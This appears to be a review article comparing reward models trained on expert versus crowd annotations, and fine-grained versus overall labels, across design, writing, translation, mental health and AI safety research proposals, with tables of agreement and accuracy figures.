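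The designers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. The average Kendall's tau between two designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether an image contained the right words, which means that two designers put between 55% and 61% of pairs in the same order. Zhu and colleagues also calculated tau for other datasets and found 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for people rating films, and 0.30 for annotators ranking images from the four best generators in HPSv2.

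The designers also marked each image for hallucinations, meaning elements that departed from the request. This was a more definite judgement, but they didn't agree on it any more closely. One designer found major hallucinations in 3% of images and another in 26%, and Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.165.

Low agreement could mean that designers share a weak preference, or that they belong to camps with opposing tastes. To distinguish between these, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. The designers' votes produced one for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there are no opposing camps.

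The absence of cycles makes it unlikely that there are several equally strong camps, but a minority could still have its own consistent taste. If three designers share one taste and two share another, the three win every vote and no cycles appear. In each group of designers, one disagreed with the others unusually often, but the rankings can't show whether that designer was careless or had a different taste.

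#### Testing existing models

Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems on these choices. Six were vision-language models with up to 33 billion parameters, which received the full brief and a description of the criterion. The other three, HPSv2.1, PickScore and LAION-Aesthetic-V2, score each image. Averaged over the nine criteria, each system's choices matched those of the majority of designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time.

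The table shows how these averages vary by criterion. The first column is the share of pairs that two designers ranked in the same order. The other columns show agreement with the majority, which tends to be slightly easier to achieve.

| Criterion | Two designers | Six vision-language models, average | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (style) | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| Mood and tone | 57% | 54% | 59% |
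| Colour harmony | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Typographic craft | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Visual hierarchy | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Overall preference (layout) | 58% | 54% | 58% |
| Requested colours | 57% | 52% | 54% |
| Requested layout | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Requested wording | 61% | 54% | 53% |

HPSv2.1 did about as well as a designer on mood, colour harmony and overall preference, but no better than guessing on typographic craft and visual hierarchy. One would expect this if lay annotators respond to mood and colour but overlook faults that designers learn to see.

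A simpler explanation, though, is one that Zhu and colleagues point out: public preference data come mostly from photographic images, which give a model little chance to learn about typography or layout. Training on ordinary people's choices between posters might correct some of this without any input from designers.

Different weights can't be the whole explanation, because the vision-language models did poorly even though they judged one named criterion at a time and didn't need to weigh it against anything else. They did best on overall preference for style and worst on visual hierarchy.

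Many of the models' answers depended on the order of the images. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave half credit if the model changed its choice of image. Depending on the model, the choice changed on 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model stuck to its choice, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time, but those may have been the easier pairs. Size didn't help much. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, with roughly 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, scored 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6%.

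The comparison was unfair to the image-scoring models on some criteria. They received only a paragraph about the purpose and audience of the design, while the designers also saw the detailed description. The text given to HPSv2.1 often left out the colours or words the client had requested. This matters less for typographic craft and visual hierarchy, which a model can score largely from the image.

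#### Training on the designers' rankings

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small head for each criterion on the designers' rankings, using a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. Among the versions that scored each image separately, the best reached 58.3%. A version that processed both images together reached 61.1%.

The trained heads' accuracy of 61.1% is well below the published single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, but about level with the corrected ceiling of 60%. Measured against the corrected ceiling, the heads did about as well as a designer, and HPSv2.1 achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

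The lower figure of 58.3% may matter more for training a generator. The version that reached 61.1% compares two images without scoring either one, so a developer would have to compare many pairs and turn the results into scores before using it as a reward. The version that reached 58.3% does score single images, and it improved on HPSv2.1 by about 4 points.

Even this may be too generous. Zhu and colleagues report the heads' accuracy on the validation split, which they also used to choose between versions. They tested the nine existing systems on the full dataset, so the figures don't come from the same pairs.

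The heads may also have learned which generators designers usually prefer. The dataset has only four, and a head that recognises the look of each one could predict many choices without judging the design. There is some reason to suspect this, because the 61.1% version was right on 65.3% of pairs where the designers were unanimous and on 60.2% where they split 3–2. If it had learned what designers like, the difference would probably be bigger, since a 3–2 split is often close to a coin toss. Testing the heads on images from a fifth generator would help settle this. Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a generator with the heads, so whether doing so would lead to better designs is untested.

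### Whether stronger models will close the gap

One objection to both studies is that the general models they tested were too weak. Zhu and colleagues did not test any frontier closed models, and the Writing Quality study used models from 2024 and early 2025.

The writing results partly support this reply. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o scored 7.5% and o3 scored 67.7%. On Art or Artifice, o3 scored higher than WQRM, although that dataset has only 72 different pairs. Giving GPT-4o five examples in the prompt also raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, though adding more had no further effect.

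But neither change raised LAMP scores much. GPT-4o scored 37.8% without examples and 40.3% with them, and o3 scored 41.4%. Newer models had become much better at recognising an acclaimed author's work, but still tended to prefer the versions of a paragraph that writers ranked lower. If current models score well above 50% on LAMP, the case for training on writers' edits is much weaker.

Law is the best example of general models doing well. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), general language models used as judges beat most fine-tuned reward models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly 87 points. A language model specialised in law had no clear advantage. Models did worse on extracting information and writing than on legal knowledge and analysis, and neither more parameters nor longer reasoning easily fixed this weakness. Much legal knowledge is written down, so a language model can learn it without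 preference labels, but that knowledge may not be enough to recognise a well-drafted document.

The results in science are less encouraging for general reward models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' judgements of research ideas with scientists' ratings of how novel, feasible and probable the ideas were. The best general reward model, from the second Skywork generation, scored between 49% and 55% on the three qualities. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on biologists' ratings scored between 62% and 69%, and one trained on social scientists' ratings did almost as well. Both models' scores exceeded the rate at which scientists agreed with one another.

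No single score could match all three ratings if the most novel ideas tend to be the least feasible. Even so, a good general model should have predicted at least one of them better than this. Skywork's second generation used 26 million curated pairs, so more and better general data evidently didn't solve the problem. A language-model judge built on o4-mini did no better, scoring between 41% and 55%, but o4-mini is well behind the best current models.

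Epoch AI, a research group, tests the newest models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the same project, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it to design a new one. Its chart was cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. But the project had to drop a more basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

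A model that produces cluttered charts may still be able to recognise them, since judging is often easier than making. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 usually preferred machine-written sections of research papers to the published originals. This is more direct evidence of poor judgement, if the originals were better. But the preference could reflect a bias towards machine prose, which would matter less in training, where the generator writes every output.

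## Whether the gain comes from expertise or from finer labels

When experts judge each aspect of quality separately, specialists replace ordinary annotators and several judgements replace one overall verdict. If the reward model improves, either change could be the reason.

The source of the gain affects how much a developer needs to spend on annotation. Zhu and colleagues paid their designers about $90 an hour, while the crowd workers in one experiment described below earned about $16.50. If finer labels produce most of the gain, a developer can keep its ordinary annotators and give them a more detailed form. If expertise produces most of it, the developer can hire specialists and ask them only which output is better.

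The effects of expertise and finer labels may also depend on each other. Suppose a reward model is 60% accurate with overall labels from ordinary annotators, 63% with labels by aspect from the same people, 66% with experts' overall labels, and 75% with experts' labels by aspect. Finer labels alone add 3 points and expertise alone adds 6, but together they add 15, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate gains. That could happen if a separate typography score helps only when the judge can see faults in typography. Measuring this interaction requires accuracy figures for all four combinations of annotator and label type.

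Some studies hold one factor fixed. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave the same crowd workers two different forms. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had one group of designers give feedback in four ways. The table lists these studies with earlier ones.

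| | Overall labels | Labels by aspect or error type |
|---|---|---|
| Broad annotators | PickScore; HPSv3; crowd scores for translations; comparisons of chatbot answers | Fine-Grained RLHF; HPSv3++; Z-Reward; ratings of chatbot answers |
| Experts | WQRM, for writing; professionals' single scores for translations; designers' feedback on interfaces | Designer TASTE; scientists' ratings of research ideas; professionals' error labels for translations |

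The interface designers often pointed out particular faults, but the researchers turned all this feedback into overall preferences before training, so it counts as overall labels.

### Finer labels from crowd workers

Wu and colleagues call their method Fine-Grained RLHF. In their study, a small language model, T5-large, answered ambiguous questions using passages from Wikipedia. Workers marked three types of error in its answers, and each type had its own reward model.

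| Error | Text that gets a score | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | A number learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

Ordinary RLHF gives an answer one reward, at its last token. Fine-Grained RLHF gives a reward at the end of each piece of text that a reward model scores:

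$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$th piece of text for error type $k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, $R_k$ is the score, and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

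Suppose an answer has two sentences without commas. The first is relevant and true, so it gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The second is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The last token also gets 0.3 times the completeness score. The penalty for the false statement falls on the sentence that contains it. With a single reward for the whole answer, the model would have to learn from many examples which sentences were at fault.

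Fifteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the labels. The researchers used a short test of the task, not of specialist knowledge, to pick them from about 70 applicants. The same workers also chose the better answer overall in pairs of answers, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these choices for comparison. Both kinds of label took about six minutes per question.

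The workers then judged the trained generators' answers to 200 test questions. The generator trained on error labels made fewer relevance and factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete 19.5% of the time, less complete 9.5% of the time, and equally complete the rest of the time. Training on overall preferences also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition.

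These tests favour the error labels, because the workers were looking for the same errors that training had targeted. The workers' overall preference is a fairer test. They preferred the generator trained on error labels for 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on overall preferences for 49 (24.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Even so, the generator trained on error labels did at least as well on the measure that should most favour training on overall preferences.

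The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. A formula produced the completeness comparisons from the workers' corrected answers, and its output is probably easier to predict than people's choices, so the gap isn't strong evidence that separate aspects are easier to learn.

Separate rewards also let the researchers adjust the generator's behaviour. Cutting the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers about 46% longer and raised their factual score from 0.76 to 0.86. When they removed the relevance reward, the generator copied long stretches of the source passages.

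Finer labels of this kind do two jobs: they name the type of error and they show where it is. Another experiment in the same study isolates the second. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Toxicity was the only aspect, and an existing toxicity detector supplied every score. One version of training rewarded the whole text with $1 - T(y)$, where $T$ is the detector's score from 0 to 1. The other gave each sentence its own reward:

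$$r_j = T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

If each sentence is rewarded for how much it lowers the toxicity score, a sentence that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4 gets −0.3. These rewards add up to a constant minus the text's final toxicity score, so they rank texts the same way as a single reward for the whole text. The only difference is when the reward arrives. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged it across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 with one per sentence. Showing where the fault lies can therefore help a great deal, even without new aspects or new judges.

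None of this required specialists, because the workers could check every fact against the passages they were given, and anyone can notice repetition. Faults that only trained people notice would be a harder test.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues tested labels that rated separate aspects of an answer but didn't mark locations in the text. Contractors from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, rated two chatbot answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people usually labelled each pair.

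The researchers trained reward models on these labels, all from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five aspects | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

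The weighted version multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair labelled "much better" counts three times as much as one labelled "slightly better". With this change, comparisons did about as well as ratings.

The reward model trained on ratings of five aspects did slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone. It did so despite an unfair advantage, since the researchers chose the weights for combining its scores by searching for the best result on RewardBench, the same benchmark used for the comparison. Helpfulness was close to an overall verdict in this data, as the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. For general chatbot answers, the four extra aspects did not improve the prediction of which answer was better. The result might differ in a specialised field,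 where qualities such as legal accuracy and readable prose may conflict more often than correctness and coherence do.

Ratings and comparisons still contained different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This probably explains why training on both ratings and comparisons gave the best result. Pairs that the researchers derived from the ratings were a poor substitute for real comparisons, since adding them left the score at 92.9.

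The choice of label mattered more when the researchers trained generators directly with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chatbot answers, the starting model scored 38.1%. Training on real comparisons raised the score to 40.4%, while training on pairs derived from ratings lowered it to 32.6%. On a harder test, Arena Hard, both kinds of training lowered the score, but training on real comparisons lowered it less.

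More detail can also make a reward model worse. The annotators had written reasons for their choices, and a model trained to write such reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to give only the verdict. In the writing study, explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did improve accuracy. The annotators' reasons followed no fixed format, which may have made them harder to learn from.

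### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation offers the clearest comparison between experts and crowds. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, six professional translators per language pair used the MQM scheme to mark errors in ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. Six other professionals gave each sentence a single score from 0 to 6, and crowd workers did the same.

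The translations came from an annual competition that had published its own ratings. Crowd workers supplied the official ratings for Chinese to English, but a mix of researchers and translators supplied those for English to German. Ten sets of translations make 45 pairs, and the table shows how many of these each method ordered the same way as the professionals' error labels.

| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
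|---|---|---|
| Professionals, one score | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, one score | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Official ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

For Chinese-to-English translation, changing the judges mattered far more than changing the form. The crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh, and it came last of nine in the official ratings. Both groups of professionals ranked it second.

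For English to German, the crowd workers did nearly as well as the professionals. The official ratings did much worse, even though many of the raters had more expertise. This may be partly because the official ratings covered fewer than half of the sentences and used different documents for different systems. Noise may also explain part of the crowd workers' poor result for Chinese, because each sentence got one crowd score but three professional scores.

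The form of judgement may matter more for a reward model, though, because it has to judge single outputs. On individual sentences, Kendall's tau between the professionals' single scores and the error labels was only about 0.5. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two forms ordered three-quarters of pairs the same way. Different people used the two forms, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between raters.

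*Experts, Errors, and Context* argues that error labels are better at separating systems of similar quality. For example, two Chinese-to-English systems were only 0.04 points apart on the professionals' single scores and 0.29 apart on the error scale, but the error scale is much wider. As a share of the range across all ten sets, the gap was only slightly larger with error labels, at about 12% compared with 9% for single scores.

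The error labels are more useful for finding out what a system does badly, which a single score would hide. Of the machine systems translating English to German, one made the fewest accuracy errors but was only average on fluency, and another was the most fluent but fell behind on accuracy.

Asking crowd workers about separate aspects of quality may not make up for their lack of training. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, crowd workers were too lenient even when they scored fluency and adequacy separately.

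### Training translation models on professionals' error labels

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained translation models directly on professional error labels, without a reward model. They used about 59,000 translations of 6,000 source texts. For each marked error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} = -|w| \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the marked words at that point in the translation. The size of the weight $w$ is the error's MQM penalty, which is 5 for a major error. If the model gives a major error a probability of 0.5, the loss is 3.5. At a probability of 0.1, it falls to 0.5.

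The model also learns to reproduce the correct text before the first error. Training excludes correct text after the first error, because it follows words that a good translation would not contain.

The researchers compared this method with others that reduce the same labels to a verdict on the whole translation. All of them also used human reference translations. The table shows scores on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors where lower is better.

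| Training method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO on pairs with different error totals | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Penalise the whole of any translation with an error | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Imitate only error-free translations | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Penalise only the marked errors | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Keeping the location of each error, rather than penalising whole translations, clearly helped in English to German but made almost no difference in Chinese to English. Imitating the error-free translations worked nearly as well in both. The results were scored only with automatic metrics. One of these, MetricX, was trained on the same professional labels, which might have favoured the method that kept error locations. COMET, which was not trained on those labels, also gave that method the highest score in both language pairs.

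The method gives punctuation errors a lower weight but otherwise ignores the type of error, so a grammar mistake and a mistranslation of equal severity count the same. The results therefore support marking where an error is and how serious it is, but they provide little evidence on separate scores for fluency and accuracy.

Google has since used similar labels in a much larger system. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models trained by reinforcement learning with five rewards. One reward model, trained on error labels from professionals, penalises the words it marks as errors. Another gives each translation a single quality score. The others measure overlap with a reference translation, unnatural wording and general abilities such as following instructions.

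Professional translators compared the largest model with Gemma 3, the general model it started from, in ten language pairs. The new model made clearly fewer or less serious errors in seven pairs and did about as well in two. In Japanese to English, its error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4. Detailed labels are useful here because a developer could see from the error types that the model mistranslated more names, while other kinds of error became less common, and would know what to fix. But the gains can't be credited to the error labels alone, because the model also learned from a large set of new translations and the researchers didn't test it without the error-marking reward.

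### Four kinds of feedback from the same designers

Wu and colleagues studied the format of feedback with experts in a more subjective field. Twenty-one professional designers at a large technology company gave feedback on web pages that a language model had written. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking a page with boxes or points and a note for each, and editing a page in design software.

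The researchers made training pairs from comments and sketches by having a language model revise the page as the designer suggested, and they counted the revision as better. For edits, they paired the designer's version with the original. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then used each one to train its own copy of the same generator. Each reward model gave only an overall score.

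Six members of the research team judged the pages without knowing which model had made them. They also chose the better page from each pair in samples of the training data, to check whether they agreed with the designers.

| Feedback | Number collected | Agreement on training pairs | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
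| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | Second best |

The sketches trained the best generator. Even 64 edits were more useful than 1,063 rankings, and training on the rankings left the generator slightly worse than before. The designers spent the same time on every task, so the result is directly relevant to a developer with a fixed budget for experts. It also suggests that expert judgements do not make good labels in every format.

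Sketches differ from comments mainly in showing where the fault is. The language model received each note with the code for the part of the page the designer had marked, so it had a better chance of making the right change. This fits the findings on toxic text and English-to-German translation, where marking the location of faults also helped.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret. Rankings compared machine-made pages after the researchers had removed the obviously bad ones, whereas each edit paired a page with a version that a professional had tried to improve. The difference between an original and its edit is probably larger and easier to see, so the low agreement on rankings doesn't prove that designers rank carelessly, though it helps explain why the rankings were poor training data.

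The evaluation was small, with 405 comparisons across six models, and the judges had worked on the project. The study also had no lay annotators. Ordinary users might have drawn equally useful boxes around overlapping text or hard-to-find buttons.

### The missing experiment

There is some evidence for every cell of the two-by-two table, but the evidence on format is stronger than the evidence on expertise. Several of these studies varied the label format and trained a model on each kind of label. None trained one reward model on experts' labels and another on ordinary annotators' labels for the same outputs. The comparisons between professional and crowd translators show who notices more, but not how much that would improve a generator.

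The missing experiment would collect both overall labels and labels by aspect from experts and from cheaper annotators, on the same outputs in a specialised field. Researchers would train four reward models from one base model, one on each set of labels, and use each to train a copy of the same generator. Experts who had supplied none of the labels would judge the generators' outputs. One version should give each group the same number of outputs to label, and another should give each the same budget, since cheaper annotators can label more for the same money. Annotators should mark the locations of errors in all four sets of labels or in none, because otherwise a benefit from showing where an error is could be mistaken for a benefit from naming its type.

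Translation would be a good place to start testing this, because *Experts, Errors, and Context* provides professional error labels, professional scores and crowd scores for the same translations. The test would only need crowd workers to mark errors in those translations by type and severity. If their marks ranked the human translations above the machine translations, as the professionals' marks do, a more detailed rating form could replace much of the expertise, but it could not if the crowd workers missed the mistranslations.

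## Whether experts can supply enough consistent labels

A reward model trained on expert judgements needs a lot of them, and experts often disagree. If two designers prefer different posters for good reasons, their labels don't give the model a single standard to learn. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so developers can't average out the noise by collecting more labels as easily as they can with crowd workers.

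How serious this is depends on the kind of disagreement. Suppose experts share a standard but make random errors, so that each label matches the standard with probability $q$. The number of labels needed to learn a weak preference is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

It takes 4 labels that are right 75% of the time to provide as much information as one error-free label, and 25 if they are right 60% of the time. Random errors therefore make expert labelling more expensive, but a model can still learn the correct judgement from enough labels. If experts hold conflicting standards, collecting more labels only measures their disagreement more precisely.

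### Designers and psychiatrists

For *DesignPref* (2025), Peng, Bigham and Wu had 20 professional designers compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code for the screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.25. They agreed most on forms (72%) and least on screens such as logins and media players (54% to 57%).

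Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some preferred light, neutral colours because they looked trustworthy, while others thought dark colours looked more premium. Some wanted a short list of options, and others wanted to see everything on one screen. These look like differences in taste, although people can usually find a reason even for a choice that was nearly random, and the designers had spent only about nine seconds on each comparison.

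Peng and colleagues argue that each designer needs a separate model. They fine-tuned a small image-and-text model on different sets of choices and tested how well it predicted what individual designers would choose.

| Training data | Choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No designers' choices | 0 | 55.1% |
| Random sample from all designers | 360 | 56.7% |
| All designers | 7,200 | 57.5% |
| One designer, ignoring strength of preference | 360 | 57.2% |
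| One designer, using strength of preference | 360 | 60.2% |

The best personal models beat the pooled model, which was trained on 20 times as much data, but only by 2.7 points. Without the designers' ratings of how strong each preference was, the personal models did no better than the pooled model, which did use those ratings. Every designer's test covered the same 120 pairs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

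None of these models had fully learned even the taste that the designers share. One designer's choice predicts a colleague's 62.4% of the time, and the majority's choice should predict it at least as well. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then beat every model in the table. Separate models may still be useful, but better shared models might make them unnecessary.

Conflicting standards are a more serious problem in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages, using a shared rubric with eight factors. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response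 could do the most damage.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one emphasised cultural context. A response that firmly directs the user to a crisis line might get a 5 from the first psychiatrist and a 1 from the second, who worries that the user will stop talking. The average is 3, so a reward model trained on averages would treat this response as no better or worse than one that both psychiatrists consider mediocre.

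Some of the disagreement may be easier to fix. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Asking raters for comparisons or rescaling their scores would remove disagreement caused by one person scoring more harshly than another. With only three raters, it's also hard to tell whether a difference reflects a school of thought or one person's habits.

### Criteria that experts can't state and scores they don't repeat

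A model that imitates one expert avoids conflicts between experts, but that expert's judgements may still be hard to learn. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, give the same scores as each of nine experts. Three of the experts were language-technology researchers and six were from the IT industry. They had scored patent-based business proposals on six aspects: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage.

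Without any information about the expert, the model exactly matched the expert's score 16% of the time on average, with a range of 2% to 34% across experts. A few examples in the prompt raised the average to 27%, and fine-tuning on a small set of the expert's scores raised it to 33%.

The experts had also filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for some scores. Lin and colleagues added this information through model editing, a method that makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. With only the expert's background, accuracy averaged 29%. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be partly rationalisations. Either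 explanation is a problem for written rubrics, although a stronger model might have made better use of the criteria.

About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. If a larger sample gave a similar result, the fine-tuned models' 33% would be close to the experts' rate of agreement with themselves.

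The edited models matched the experts' scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% of the time on competitive advantage, 6% on need and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the easier aspects depend mainly on the proposal's text and the harder ones on outside knowledge. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since a proposal's author can easily exaggerate it. Random guessing on a five-point or ten-point scale would do better than 4%, so the models probably tended to score innovativeness too high or too low. They might still have put the proposals in roughly the right order, which is what matters for training a generator.

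### Researchers' ratings of AI safety proposals

Proposal TASTE tests whether experts who disagree at first can still produce consistent labels. In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5 for overall quality and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

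Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Chance is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The reported improvement in agreement from 53% to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Discussion alone did not help, and selecting confident preferences alone raised agreement to 59%. Combining the two raised it to 68%, but that figure comes from only 58 comparisons, so the extra 9 points could be luck. Discussion may have lowered agreement among less confident researchers because each pair settled on a view the other pair didn't share.

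Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which may take an experiment to settle. In 21%, the researchers differed over a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty, or over how to weigh them. Scoring aspects separately would therefore have resolved at most about a fifth of the disagreements.

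#### What filtering does to the target

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored, after discussion, at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. They allowed pairs from different prompts, since a researcher's scores were meant to be comparable across prompts. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to 10 appearances left 92.

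To estimate how well experts would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone outside the original researcher's discussion pair. In the 85 pairs of proposals where these scores gave a clear preference, the higher score matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. The two scores often came from different people, one of whom might be harsher than the other. When the same person scored both proposals, the scores matched the label 83% of the time, but this covers only 50 pairs.

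The researchers' scores imply 540 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt, but only 19 passed the confidence and score-gap filters. The 77% therefore describes agreement on differences that at least one researcher found large and obvious, and experts would agree less often about two typical proposals.

The filter also gives confident people more influence. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the scores from people outside the discussion pair contradicted the label. Four proposals appear in 10 pairs each, and estimated expert accuracy falls to about 70% without them.

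This is reasonable for a benchmark, because a test with random labels would be useless. But the same pairs would be too easy to teach a reward model much about choosing between two good proposals.

#### How well models predicted the researchers

The 19 models tested, all released by July 2026, scored between 41% and 60%. Fable 5 did best, and its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results don't distinguish most of the models from chance or from one another. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and experts about 70%, a much smaller gap than on the full benchmark.

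Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Researchers and models were both instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered the prompt, but the models often judged same-prompt pairs on that basis. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so some of the gap between models and experts comes from a correctable bias.

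Showing the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Remedies and what they assume

Averaging works if experts share a standard and make independent errors. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts' ratings has a reliability of

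$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is the designers' alpha of 0.25, the average of five designers' ratings has a reliability of 0.63, and the average of twelve designers' ratings has a reliability of 0.80. If $\rho$ is 0.09, the lowest figure for the psychiatrists, it would take about 40 psychiatrists to reach 0.80. Even then, the average might be a compromise that no psychiatrist would defend.

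Soft labels keep the split between experts instead of recording only the winner. If three of five designers choose poster A, the label is 0.6. Weighting by agreement goes further and makes the clearer pairs count for more. A Bradley–Terry loss with both is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i a_i\big[p_i \log \sigma(s_A-s_B) + (1-p_i)\log \sigma(s_B-s_A)\big]$$

For each pair $i$, $p_i$ is the share of experts who chose A and $a_i$ is the pair's weight. The loss is smallest at a score gap of 0.41 for a 3–2 split and 1.39 for a 4–1 split. If the label recorded only the majority's choice, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the model would learn to be overconfident about pairs that closely divided the experts.

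*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. But soft labels, like the Bradley–Terry model, can't distinguish a weak shared preference from a split between two groups with opposing preferences. Weighting pairs by agreement treats those with split votes as less important, which would be a mistake for responses about suicide.

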